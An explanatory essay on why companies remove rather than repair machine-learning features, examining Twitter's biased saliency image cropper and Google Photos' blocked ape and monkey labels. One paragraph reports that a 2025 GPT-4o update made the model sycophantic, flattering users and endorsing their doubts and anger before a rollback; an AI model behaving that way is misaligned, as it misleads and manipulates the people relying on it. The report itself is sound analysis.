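# Removing algorithmic features instead of repairing them, and what this shows about control

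## What it means to remove a feature instead of repairing it

Many products have features that rely on learned patterns. A phone sorts photographs by what they show, a social network crops a picture around the part most likely to draw the eye, and a recruiting program scores job applicants. When such a feature goes wrong in public, the company that owns it can repair, restrict, or remove it. Repair stops the unwanted behaviour and keeps the feature running. Removal, also called withdrawal or switching off, ends the feature permanently or until further notice. Twitter removed its automatic image cropping in 2021, and Amazon gave up an experimental program that rated applicants from one to five stars. Google instead restricted its photo app, where it has blocked the labels for apes and monkeys since 2015.

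*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader term, "abandonment", for an organisation's decision to stop developing, deploying or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. The term therefore also covers projects that customers never saw.

### How a learned system gets its behaviour

In ordinary software, a person writes the rules. A tax program multiplies income by a rate because a programmer typed that instruction, and if the rate is wrong, someone can find the line and correct it. A learned system's behaviour comes from patterns fitted to data. Its programmers write the fitting procedure, but not the rules it produces.

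Take an invented example, a photo app that tags pictures. Its developers collect a million photographs, each with a label that a person supplied: dog, beach, teapot, cocktail shaker. The core of the app is a long formula, f, with several million adjustable numbers, its parameters, or θ for short. From the pixels x of a photograph the formula computes a score between 0 and 1 for every label on the list. At first θ is random and the scores are nonsense. The training procedure then measures the error on a batch of photographs, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller, and repeats this a great many times. In symbols, it looks for the θ that minimises

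Σ error( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

which is the sum, over all the photographs i, of the gap between the scores and the right label y. Nobody chooses the final numbers, and there is usually no single one of them that stands for teapots.

A customer photographs the lidded steel urn on a shelf that holds her mother's ashes. The app tags the picture "cocktail shaker" with a score of 0.83, compared with 0.11 for "urn". A week later, it adds the picture to an automatic album of parties, and she posts a screenshot.

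The fault is hard to locate. The program that runs the formula may be a few hundred lines long, it contains nothing about urns or shakers, and every line works as intended. The most likely cause is the million photographs, which included thousands of shakers and perhaps thirty urns, nearly all ceramic. But the error measure may have contributed, since it treats this mistake as no worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. The step that shrinks each picture before the formula processes it may also have contributed by wiping out the engraving. All three may be involved. *Who's the Leader?* (2025), a study of novices who debugged machine-learning code with ChatGPT's help, contrasts ordinary bugs, which tend to have one matching fix, with machine-learning problems, which can compound and interact. Two of the faults in its test script were bugs in the code, and another came from the distribution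 of the data. Experience helps only partly, since many developers lack a full mental model of the training process and debug by trial and error, according to *DeepFix* (2026), a paper that introduces a testing tool for such software. The difficulty is greater for the largest systems. As of January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), researchers could not explain in terms people understand how general-purpose AI arrives at its outputs.

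The cause of an unwanted behaviour can sometimes be found, even when no line of code produces it directly. Late in 2025 OpenAI noticed that its language models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors; use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after one release. No line of code inserted these words. Months later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit largely to a reward signal, a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others. Staff had designed this one to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and it gave higher scores to answers containing the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

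### The model and the feature

The goblins also show why it matters exactly what an owner switches off. A feature is a function that users use directly, such as tagging or automatic albums, and is different from a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent usage of "model" and "system" across several hundred papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and proposed its own definitions. For present-day neural networks, it defines a model as the trained parameters together with their architecture, and a system as one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, standing instructions to a language model, settings and databases are outside the model. Output filters belong to the system, though a filter with its own trained parameters may count as part of a model.

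In the photo app, f and θ make up the model, and three features use it: the tags, the search box and the party albums. The company can remove any of these features without changing θ. OpenAI did something close to this when it retired ChatGPT's Nerdy personality in March 2026. That personality had produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the mentions fell after it was retired. Yet GPT-5.5, a later model that never offered the personality, mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. The habit had spread through training to answers outside the Nerdy setting, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction to suppress the mentions.

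Regulators face the same limit. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over OpenAI's use of personal data to train the underlying model, and service resumed after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the ban applied to the service, while the data may already have affected the model.

### From retraining to deletion

The owner of the photo app can do nothing or choose among several responses, ranked here by bluntness, meaning how much of the automated function customers lose. The mildest active response is to retrain the model on better data. The team gathers two thousand pictures of urns, including steel ones, and runs the training again. Customers keep every feature, and with luck the urn now scores as an urn. But retraining changes θ throughout, so the scores for teapots and thermos flasks move as well. This makes it one of the most sweeping changes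 to the model, even though it is the mildest for customers.

Practitioners often try to repair a feature by collecting more training data. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), a study of people who build such systems in industry, reports that 73% of survey respondents whose teams had tried to address a fairness problem had done this. Teams largely guessed how much data to collect. One developer of an image captioner complained that the first estimate was often wrong, which is a problem when each answer takes two weeks. The same captioner misidentified major celebrities from some countries, and nobody on the team knew what all of them looked like.

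The team could instead leave the photographs alone and change the objective, the quantity that training minimises. For example, it might count the error fifty times whenever the model scores an urn as a shaker. This also requires retraining, which produces a new θ and probably lower shaker scores for anything made of steel with a lid. Researchers also have more targeted methods, which edit one association inside a model or remove the influence of particular data. Changing a threshold takes less work and leaves the model unchanged. Suppose the app shows a tag whenever the score passes 0.6, and the team raises the threshold for "cocktail shaker" to 0.9. The app then stops tagging the urn, which scores 0.83, but it also stops tagging any real shaker that scores 0.85.

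An output block is a rule that stops certain outputs from appearing but leaves the model unchanged. If the team removes "cocktail shaker" from the labels that the app may show, the urn will no longer get that tag, but bartenders' photos of real shakers will lose it too. The model still gives the urn a score of 0.83, so if the album maker reads the scores directly, it will keep filing urns under parties until somebody blocks the label there as well. Several teams in the 2018 study preferred local fixes like this because they feared side effects from deeper changes, and some found that the censoring itself harmed certain groups of users. A gentler variant changes the vocabulary. One team, whose captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, replaced both words with "healthcare professional".

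Some kinds of training are closer to blocking a capability than they appear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's ratings to shape a model's answers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note in *Deployment corrections*, a guide to handling incidents with advanced AI models, that this steers the model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability to produce them.

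A rollback replaces the faulty version with an earlier one, so it helps only if the fault is new. If last month's model tagged urns correctly, the team can reinstall it, though customers lose whatever else the update brought. If every version since launch has confused urns with shakers, no earlier version will fix the problem. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, but OpenAI had a good earlier version to restore. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff patched the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night, began a full rollback on the Monday and needed about 24 hours to complete it. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and the company's early view was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.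 A rollback undoes all the changes at once, so staff don't need to find out first which one was to blame.

Handing the decision to people keeps the function but gives up some of the automation. Staff could check every picture bound for an album, or the app could ask the customer to confirm each tag, though a bereaved daughter asked to confirm the tag "cocktail shaker" would be little better off. The model still errs as often as before, so correcting its errors depends on whether the people checking its output are able and allowed to overrule it. Idaho used a formula built on corrupt data to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with disabilities, and the reviewers of appeals felt that they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) includes this case in its classification of known AI failures by cause.

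To remove the feature, the company ends the party albums. Urns can no longer appear in them, but customers also lose the albums of actual parties, which they liked. The model can stay in service behind the search box, where a search for "cocktail shaker" still brings up the photo of the urn. European law does not require an owner to attempt a repair first. Under *Article 20* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, the provider of a non-compliant high-risk system must bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". The high-risk category includes hiring software but is unlikely to include photo tags. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to an annotated edition of *Article 20*.

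The bluntest response is to delete the model. The company erases θ, and every feature that depended on it stops working. Unless the company also erases the million photographs, the same team could use them to train much the same model again. Tags already saved in customers' libraries also remain. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) calls outputs that linger in records after a system has gone "data debris". Among the most drastic responses, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish pulling a model from the market, cutting the power to its machines, destroying it along with its data, and barring its return until independent reviewers approve. They expect any shutdown to hurt customers more than a targeted restriction would, since it can break whatever customers have built on the model.

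### What "unfixable" can mean

An owner who removes a feature may call it unfixable, and the word has three meanings that people easily run together.

Removing a feature can mean that it is impossible to repair. Some families keep ashes in an ordinary ginger jar, and no amount of retraining on photographs will teach a program to distinguish it from an identical jar in the kitchen. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* separates impossible tasks from engineering failures. Its examples include programs meant to detect criminality from a face, which has no plausible link to criminality, and many predictive policing tools, which would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur that do not exist and never will. These judgments are open to dispute, and the paper acknowledges that they sometimes rest on contested moral or philosophical grounds.

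Removing a feature can also mean that a repair is possible but would cost more than the feature is worth. Collecting two thousand photographs of urns is a lot of work for a tag that few customers want. Firms differ on when collecting more data is worthwhile. In the 2018 study, one developer of an image captioner described it as a last resort because of the expense, while a manager on another captioning team called it the usual starting point.

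Removing a feature can also mean that the task should not be automated at all, in which case the objection would stand even if the repair succeeded. A customer could reasonably hold that no software should sort pictures of her dead family and friends, however accurately. Johnson and colleagues make the same point about surveillance, where a more accurate tool can still violate civil rights.

### Two readings of removal, and five questions

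Removing a feature can be read in two opposite ways. It may show that the firm has kept control, because it found a behaviour it did not want and was able to end it. Or it may show that the firm has lost a finer kind of control, the ability to change one behaviour as intended without unwanted changes elsewhere, and removed the feature because nothing more precise would work. Choosing between these readings requires details beyond the removal itself, and five questions help identify the ones that matter.

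1. Was a repair known? If engineers had a working fix on the table, inability cannot explain the removal.
2. Did the owner try it? A failed attempt is much better evidence of lost control than a decision not to bother.
3. What did the feature contribute to the business? Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had yet gathered many dependent products. They worry that firms will be less willing to pull a model once much else relies on it.
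4. What reason did the owner give? Often there is none on record, and a stated reason may be chosen with lawyers and newspapers in mind.
5. Did the function survive elsewhere? If the albums have gone and the search box still runs on the same θ, the company has removed a place where customers saw the mistake, and the urn still scores 0.83.

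## Twitter's automatic image cropping, 2018–2021

Twitter's timeline, the scrolling page of posts, showed photographs in boxes of a few fixed proportions, so Twitter cropped the previews and readers clicked on them to see the whole picture. At first, Twitter used a face detector to choose the crop. The detector looked for the most prominent face, and Twitter used the middle of the picture if it found none, but it often missed faces and sometimes detected faces that were not there. In January 2018, Twitter announced a replacement that used saliency, a model's estimate of how likely people are to look at each part of an image.

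Researchers measure saliency with eye trackers, which record where people look in a picture. Faces, text, animals and other areas of high contrast attract attention. A neural network trained on these recordings can predict where people would look in a new photograph. The best networks were too slow for a site that received millions of images a day, so Twitter's engineers trained a smaller network to imitate a group of large ones, then removed the parts that took a lot of computation but contributed little to its performance. Together, these two steps made cropping ten times faster.

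### From scores to a crop

The learned model was only one part of the cropper, and ordinary code did the rest. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, set out the procedure:

1. The software divides the picture into a grid of points, and the model predicts a saliency score for each point.
2. The code picks the point with the highest score. Mathematicians call this operation argmax.
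3. The code compares the left and right halves of the map of scores. If they nearly mirror each other, it ignores the chosen point and crops around the middle of the picture.
4. Otherwise it crops around the chosen point, trimming either the width or the height, and shifts the crop if it would run over the edge.

The code repeats the cropping for each shape of box that Twitter's apps and website need.

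Suppose a photograph is 1,200 pixels wide and 1,800 tall, and the preview must be 675 pixels tall. The cropper keeps the full width and centers the preview vertically on the highest-scoring point. If that point is on a face 400 pixels from the top, the preview runs from about 62 to 737 pixels. If it is instead on a printed number 1,000 pixels down, the preview runs from about 662 to 1,337 pixels and leaves out the head, even if the face scored only slightly lower.

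### The users' tests of September 2020

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted a picture of himself next to a Black man who had attended an online meeting with him. The preview showed only Madland. A day later, the cryptographic engineer Tony Arcieri posted two tall images, each with a portrait of Senator Mitch McConnell, a white gap, and a portrait of former president Barack Obama. McConnell was at the top of one and the bottom of the other. Both previews showed McConnell, according to *Twitter says its image-cropping algorithm was biased, so it’s ditching it*, a CNN report published by KRDO.

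Over the weekend many other users tried variations. Engadget's *Twitter has 'more analysis to do' after algorithm shows possible racial bias* reports that Obama appeared in the preview once Arcieri inverted the colours, and that another user changed the result with a higher-contrast smile. The computer scientist Matt Blaze noticed that the outcome seemed to depend on which of Twitter's apps displayed the picture. These tests showed that the crop could go wrong, but a few striking pictures cannot establish how often it did. One user tried to settle the question with 92 trials on portraits from the Chicago Faces Dataset, a collection of standardised photographs for research, but Yee and colleagues considered that too few as well.

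Twitter answered that its tests before release had found no racial or gender bias. Its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the method. Staff combined two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which had the higher saliency score. They compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and men with women, using only 200 trials for each comparison. With that many trials, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, so if the true rate at which white faces won against Black faces was 54%, the test would have missed the difference about four times in five.

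In the same post, dated 1 October, Twitter promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give people more control over how their pictures appeared. This was 13 days after Madland's post, and Twitter's new analysis was still under way, so the study that followed cannot be the whole reason for the removal.

### Who won the crop

Yee and two colleagues, all Twitter employees, needed photographs of people whose race and gender were on record. They collected pictures of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and called the dataset WikiCeleb. They sorted the images by US census categories and kept four groups: 621 images of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men. These total 2,788, but the paper gives WikiCeleb's size as 4,073. The difference may be due to the ethnic groups and subgroups with few images that the researchers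 discarded, but they give no breakdown.

Four groups make six pairs. For each pair, the researchers drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and ran the model on the combined image. The photograph containing the highest-scoring point won. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times per pair.

Their yardstick was demographic parity, the idea that when the cropper has to leave somebody out, it should leave out members of each group about equally often. They counted a failure of parity, or disparate impact, when

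P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 − ε

Here R = 1 means the highest-scoring point is on a given person, A is that person's group, and ε is how much inequality the analyst will tolerate. With perfect parity, the highest-scoring point falls on a member of each group half the time, and the ratio is 1.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the algorithm favored women over men in about 58 of 100 comparisons, 8 points above parity. It favored white people over Black people by 4 points, with a gap of 7 points among women and 2 among men. The gender and racial differences could compound, with white women favored over Black men 63.5% of the time.

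Whether these gaps count as disparate impact depends partly on ε. The ratio is 42/58, or 0.72, for men against women and 46/54, or 0.85, for Black against white people. If ε is 0.2, the cut-off is 0.8, so the cropper fails on gender and passes on race overall, but fails on race among women, where the ratio is 43/57, or 0.75. The researchers relied on statistical significance instead and treated anything beyond 51% as a sign of favouritism in the dataset.

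The 51% threshold comes from a one-point margin of error, which covers only the chance involved in drawing pairs from the photographs in the dataset. The 213 pictures of white women each appeared in about 47 comparisons on average, and repeating the pairings cannot show how a different 213 pictures would have fared. The study establishes a consistent lean in WikiCeleb, but it is weaker evidence for the exact size of the lean among the pictures people posted on Twitter.

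The researchers could not say for certain what caused the racial and gender gaps. Rescaling every image to the same height made no significant difference. When they scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the gender gap remained but the racial gap changed. Among men, the advantage shifted from white to Black people, and among women, the white advantage shrank. A face's score therefore depended partly on what was next to it. Most WikiCeleb photographs have dark backgrounds, so lighter skin may have contrasted more with the combined picture. Dark eyes against light skin may have had a similar effect. The researchers call these explanations speculative and add that contrast would not excuse the outcome.

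They also did not examine the training data. Jutta Williams, a product lead on Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, was more willing to blame it. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* reports that the volunteers in eye-tracking studies are often college students, and in it Williams describes such models as multiplying an unconscious bias 100 million times. If the bias came from the eye-tracking recordings, better ones might have reduced it, but a more accurate model of human attention might have reproduced it if the cause was contrast.

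### Argmax bias and the possible repairs

One contributor to the problem was easier to locate because it was in the ordinary code. If two friends' faces in a photograph score 0.51 and 0.49, the model rates them as almost equally likely to attract attention. But argmax always takes the higher score, so every preview centres on the first friend, no matter how many people post the photograph. If the preview is too small for both faces, nobody scrolling past sees the second friend. Yee and colleagues call this amplification of small differences argmax bias. It matters more on a social network than in a private album because a few images spread very widely, each time with the same crop. The code would also break an exact tie the same way every time.

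Argmax may also have contributed to the gender gap. The highest saliency scores tended to be higher in women's photographs than in men's, but the median scores showed no such difference. Scores therefore varied more in women's photographs without being higher overall, and argmax favors more variable images because it uses only the highest score.

Engineers could have replaced argmax without retraining the model. Some croppers use the whole map of scores, for example by choosing the crop with the largest total saliency. The ratings below come from Yee and colleagues, who compared six approaches, including Twitter's own. "Competing points" are several places in a picture with nearly equal scores.

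| Approach | Who chooses the focal point | Images with a satisfactory crop | Risk with competing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score (Twitter's cropper) | Software | Majority | High |
| Sampling in proportion to the scores | Software, by lot | High | Reduced |
| Averaging the points, weighted by score, or the top few | Software | High | Reduced |
| Choice among the top few points | User, from a shortlist | Higher | Greatly reduced |
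| Free choice of focal point | User | All | None |
| No crop, or padding to fit the box | Nobody | All | None |

Under sampling, the two friends would each appear in roughly half of the thousand previews, but the same picture could be cropped differently each time, and occasionally the crop would land on a patch of carpet. Sampling also leaves the scores unchanged, so if one face scored 0.8 and the other 0.2, the second would still be left out most of the time. Averaging gives the same crop for the same picture, but a small edit, such as a line of text at the bottom, can move it. If the friends are at opposite edges of the photograph, the average falls on the wall between them.

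Letting users choose among the top few points keeps some of the automation but requires a little work from them. The shortlist may still miss what they care about, especially if all the points cluster in one corner. Letting users pick any focal point solves that, and one tap would be enough for every box shape, though people who don't care about their crops may find it a nuisance. Showing the full picture requires no prediction, but very tall or wide images shrink until they are hard to read or leave large blank margins.

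Twitter could also have combined these approaches by keeping the saliency model, asking users to confirm the crop only when the most salient points lay far apart, and letting anyone move the focal point. Yee and colleagues suggest this hybrid but did not test it, and they note that comparing the options properly would take a user study. Twitter's posts describe trying only one alternative on users, the uncropped photograph. Twitter had several partial repairs to choose from, but it removed the feature with no record of having tried any of them and failed.

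### Crops that missed the head

Users had also complained that previews of women sometimes showed the chest or legs and left out the face. Critics call this the male gaze, a term from film theory for presenting women as objects for heterosexual men to look at. Two studies of the same cropper reached very different figures for how often this happened.

To test the cropping model for a male gaze, Yee and colleagues used 100 WikiCeleb images each of men and women. They chose images with more than one salient region that were at least 1.25 times as tall as they were wide, and so more likely to show a full body. In each group, no more than 3 of the 100 crops missed the head, and those focused on things like a badge or the number on a sports jersey. Smaller samples of images showing bare chests, sleeveless tops and low necklines gave the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the model probably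 did not encode a male gaze, but called the analysis preliminary.

Many of the pictures that users had complained about came from red-carpet events, so for *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane gathered 336 photographs from seven albums of such events on a Disney television account. Every picture showed a woman's full body in front of a background covered in logos. Twitter's cropper focused on the body in 138 of them, or 41%. Across the albums, the rate ranged from 19% at one Emmy awards event to 79% at one edition of the ESPY sports awards.

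The choice of images explains most of the gap between 3% and 41%. Both studies found that the cropper tended to give text and symbols high scores. WikiCeleb photographs occasionally contain a jersey number, whereas red-carpet backdrops have logos beside every part of the body. In the tall photograph described earlier, a sponsor's name 1,000 pixels down would have the same effect as the printed number. Sometimes the highest score fell on a logo near the face, and the crop looked fine. The 138 bad crops therefore understate how often the model gave its highest score to something other than the woman's face.

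Neither figure gives the rate for Twitter as a whole, because neither sample represents what people posted there. For a woman posting her own red-carpet photograph, 41% is the more relevant figure. As Yee and colleagues accept, the harmless cause made little difference to viewers, who saw a woman's body without her head and knew nothing about logos.

Prabhu and colleagues ran the same 336 photographs through cropping tools from Google and Apple. Google's cut off part of the face in three, and Apple's in none. The Apple test combined Apple's saliency scores with Twitter's cropping code, so the difference from Twitter's results must have come from the scores. A learned model could evidently keep to the faces in these pictures, so repairing this fault looks more promising than Twitter's own study suggests.

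Changing models would not have solved the unequal treatment, however. In another test, the researchers stacked two portraits from the Chicago Faces Dataset with a white gap between them, copying the proportions of the Obama and McConnell image. They made 500 images for each of the six pairs of groups. Twitter's cropper kept the white woman in 409 of the 500 images that paired her with a Black woman, while Apple's model kept the Black woman in 396. Google's tool cropped to the blank middle in 17 to 22% of cases, cutting out both faces.

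The 409 out of 500 is 82%, far above the 57% that Yee and colleagues measured for white women against Black women. The earlier 92-trial experiment, which used the same collection of portraits, had leaned towards Black faces. Yee and colleagues thought its plain white background explained the reversal, but this does not fit easily with the later result. Prabhu and colleagues found that changing the lighting, background or proportions could greatly change the outcome, and they warn that anyone could tune such a test to support a conclusion chosen in advance. This sensitivity is the best evidence that Twitter lacked fine-grained control, though the company did not rely on it. Engineers might have equalised the cropper on WikiCeleb and found it just as uneven on the next set of pictures.

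### The case against automating the choice

Twitter's stated reason for the removal was different, and was an objection to automating the task at all. In a May 2021 post, the company concluded that how to crop a picture is "a decision best made by people", and added that the concern would remain even with perfect equality between groups.

Yee and colleagues first argue that parity is an incomplete measure. It tracks how often each group is chosen for the crop, but the meaning of a crop depends on the picture. They give the example of a photograph of two people, one with lighter skin and one with darker. Showing only the darker-skinned person means one thing if the two are software engineers and another if they are criminals. A cropper could choose each person half the time and still reinforce a stereotype in both cases. The researchers call this representational harm, a depiction that reinforces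 the subordination of a group.

The researchers then question whether every picture has a best, or even an acceptable, crop that eye-tracking data can predict. Where strangers tend to look may differ from what the person posting wants to show. Someone might post a group photograph because of the friend at the edge, and the cropper cannot detect that reason. The stakes were higher on Twitter because people discussed sensitive subjects there and a post could reach millions. They allow that automatic cropping may suit settings with smaller audiences and less sensitive content.

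The argument supports giving users control, but it is less clear that it requires removing the model. Under the hybrid approach, users would have seen a suggested crop and could have changed it, which would have given them control while sparing most of them the work of cropping. A defender of removal can reply that people rarely change a default, so the model would still have determined most crops. The strength of that reply depends on how often users would have changed the suggested crop, and Yee and colleagues had no data on this.

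Twitter's replacement was also simpler than a choice of crops. Photographs of standard proportions appeared in full, and the screen for writing a tweet showed how they would look in the timeline. A user who wanted a different crop had to make it before posting. The software still cropped extremely long or wide images automatically, around the centre. This method ignores faces, but it can still cut off people near the edges of an image.

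Twitter had introduced cropping to keep photographs a consistent size and let readers see more tweets at a glance. It gave up some of that benefit when it removed the feature, because full pictures take up more room. Twitter reports positive feedback from the people who tried full pictures, and no customers had built products on the cropper. This made the feature easy to remove, which may have mattered as much to the decision as the principle did.

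### The bias bounty

Twitter continued to study the cropper after starting to remove it. Software companies often run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In July 2021 Twitter (2021) applied the idea to bias in a competition it called the industry's first. It shared the saliency model and cropping code again, and from 30 July to 6 August anyone could submit evidence of harms that its own study had missed. The prizes totalled $7,000, according to Tech Brew (2021).

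Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize for finding that the model favoured young, slim and light-skinned faces. Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people* adds that beauty filters could shift the scores in this direction. Other winners found that the cropper rarely selected people in wheelchairs, favoured emojis with lighter skin tones, and was more likely to show English text than Arabic script in memes.

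These findings suggest that a repair would have had to address more than race and gender. The original study covered two races and two genders, a limitation that Yee acknowledged to Tech Brew. Adding two more characteristics with two values each, such as age and disability, would increase the number of groups from four to 16 and the number of pairwise comparisons from six to 120. Equalising results across all 16 groups would be much harder than closing the gaps Twitter had published, and would still leave out body shape and the script on a sign.

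The competition's scoring gave entries more points for harms that might affect more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged research on small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harms.

### Where the cropper stayed in use

Twitter removed the cropper in stages. In March 2021 it began showing full photographs in single-image tweets to a small group of users on phones, and on 5 May it extended this to everyone on Android and iOS. Later that month, according to KRDO, a spokesperson said that the saliency model was still cropping pictures on Twitter's website and in tweets with several images. Participants in the bounty were therefore examining a model still in use, and in September the company told Tech Brew that retiring it was a work in progress.

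Twitter extended the change to its website on 10 November 2021, almost 14 months after Madland's post. Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* noted that images still appeared cropped in tweets embedded on other sites and in previews of linked articles. The saliency model may not have produced those crops. *Cleverly Cropping Images on Twitter using AI*, a web developer's blog post (Bramus, 2020), had reported 18 months earlier that saliency cropping worked on Twitter's own site but not in embedded tweets, so a simpler rule had probably cropped the images in embedded tweets all along.

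For tweets with several images, however, Twitter had confirmed that it used the model, and it said in May that it was working on improvements. Republic World's *Twitter users on web will now see full-size images, platform removes auto-cropping* (2021) reproduces posts in which Twitter's support account announced the change for single images on phones in May and its extension to the web in November. Those posts give no date for ending saliency cropping in tweets with several images.

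## Google Photos' blocked labels for apes and monkeys, since 2015

Twitter removed a whole feature because of errors in its cropper. Six years earlier, Google had responded to a more offensive error in its photo app by removing only one word from the app's labels.

In May 2015 Google released Google Photos as a separate app that sorted customers' pictures by the people, places and objects in them. Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that the app had labelled pictures of himself and a friend "gorillas" and posted about it on Twitter. By the start of July the company was apologising. Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, replied to Alciné on Twitter and, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, ranked the error high among the bugs one never wants to see.

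According to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), Zunger also said that the app had labelled people of all races as dogs. Labelling Black people as gorillas was much worse because racists have likened Black people to apes for centuries, a history that the pixels of a photograph don't convey.

Zunger promised longer-term fixes to the app's language, meaning words it should use carefully for photos of people, and to its image recognition, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. In the meantime, Google stopped applying the label "gorilla" to groups of photos. This output block was meant to be temporary, but Google kept it in place.

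### How the block works and what it costs

*Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes an earlier version of Google's photo labelling. The team started with about 2,000 classes, such as "flower" or "car", and trained a neural network on some 5,000 images of each. It launched with only the 1,100 most precise classes, meaning those whose labels were most often correct when applied. Google was therefore already dropping labels to control quality, and had discarded nearly half of them before launch.

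High precision is a poor safeguard against the 2015 error. If an app labels 1,000 pictures "gorilla" and 999 of them show gorillas, its precision is 99.9%, but the remaining picture could still be of Alciné and his friend.

In a system of this kind, a block can be a few lines of ordinary code that delete any label on a blocklist. A search then compares the customer's search term with the remaining labels and other information, such as the date or any text in the picture. Such code is quick to write and easy to check. It works on every picture, including kinds that nobody thought to test, because it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. For the same reason, it also removes the label from pictures of real gorillas.

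The same confusion can also appear under a label that is not blocked. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, tested this in 2021 after a Berlin lawyer noticed that his iPhone had filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". Apple gave that label to one picture of cartoon characters with darker skin, but not to a slightly modified version. Google's commercial image-labelling service labelled the darker characters "Mammals" but not the lighter ones. Adding a dark overlay to the skin of other cartoon characters made Google's service choose an animal label in most cases. The test used only a few drawings, so it gives no error rate for photographs. Apple's labels were also erratic for other people, and had put a white colleague's children under "Animal" too.

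The same problem arose on an iPhone in 2025. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos*, William Damien describes searching his phone for "dog" and finding a black-and-white portrait of his late grandmother, who was born in Ghana. He could not correct the result except by deleting the picture. A company could block the label "dog" too, but this would affect many more customers than blocking "gorilla", because more of them search for their dogs.

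Lists of forbidden words have gaps. The Conversation's *Google's algorithms discriminate against women and people of colour* argues that Google tends to cut back a feature when critics point out racism in it. Another example it gives is autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a search. Google had stopped completing "Latinos are" but still completed "Latinas are". Google has since also blocked its AI-written summaries for some searches.

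### The tests of 2018 and 2023

From outside, a blocked label looks the same as one the model never learned, so testers have to compare searches. WIRED magazine did this in 2018 with 40,000 images, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Đuđić Kalinin, in *There, I fixed it*, reports that the app was impressive at finding all kinds of animals but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". A Google spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the company had blocked "gorilla" in 2015 and the other three words later.

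WIRED also searched for people by race. "African American" brought up only a photo of a grazing antelope. "Black man" and "black woman" brought up black-and-white photos of people, sorted by gender but not by skin colour. Google seems to have carried out the linguistic half of Zunger's promise by avoiding racial labels.

In 2023 The New York Times compared the photo services of Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft using 44 images of people, animals and objects. That is far too few to measure how often a service makes mistakes, but it can reveal a block, which fails every time. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos and none of the primates that the reporters searched for, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*. Taken together, the two tests suggest that the block had grown:

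| Search in Google Photos | WIRED, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |

The change in the last two rows could come from differences between the photo collections. A wider block is more likely, because a Google spokesman told the Times that the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. Google Photos therefore labelled fewer primates than before, despite eight years of progress in image recognition.

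Apple Photos behaved similarly. It found most animals, but a search for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the word itself, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. This would be expected if Apple had blocked visual labels but not text search. Apple declined to comment, so the block is unconfirmed but well supported. *Suggested searches in Apple Photos* (2019), a blog post by an iPhone user who had gorilla pictures, reports that a search for "gorilla" found nothing and that the app offered "Mammal" or "Elephant" instead. A month later, another customer complained on Apple's support forum, in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), that a search for "monkey" failed while a search for "animals" brought up the monkeys.

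The other two services are harder to interpret. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 587*, Microsoft's OneDrive identified no animals at all, and Amazon Photos applied its labels too broadly. Business2Community lists both companies among those that had disabled the label, but OneDrive's failure to identify any animal is not evidence that Microsoft had a special rule for gorillas.

### Whether Google could have repaired it

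Former employees named two causes to The New York Times: too few photographs of Black people in the training data, and too little testing before release. PetaPixel attributes the first explanation to Google itself. The obvious remedies are to collect more such photographs and recruit more testers, and other firms did later reduce their measured errors on darker-skinned faces.

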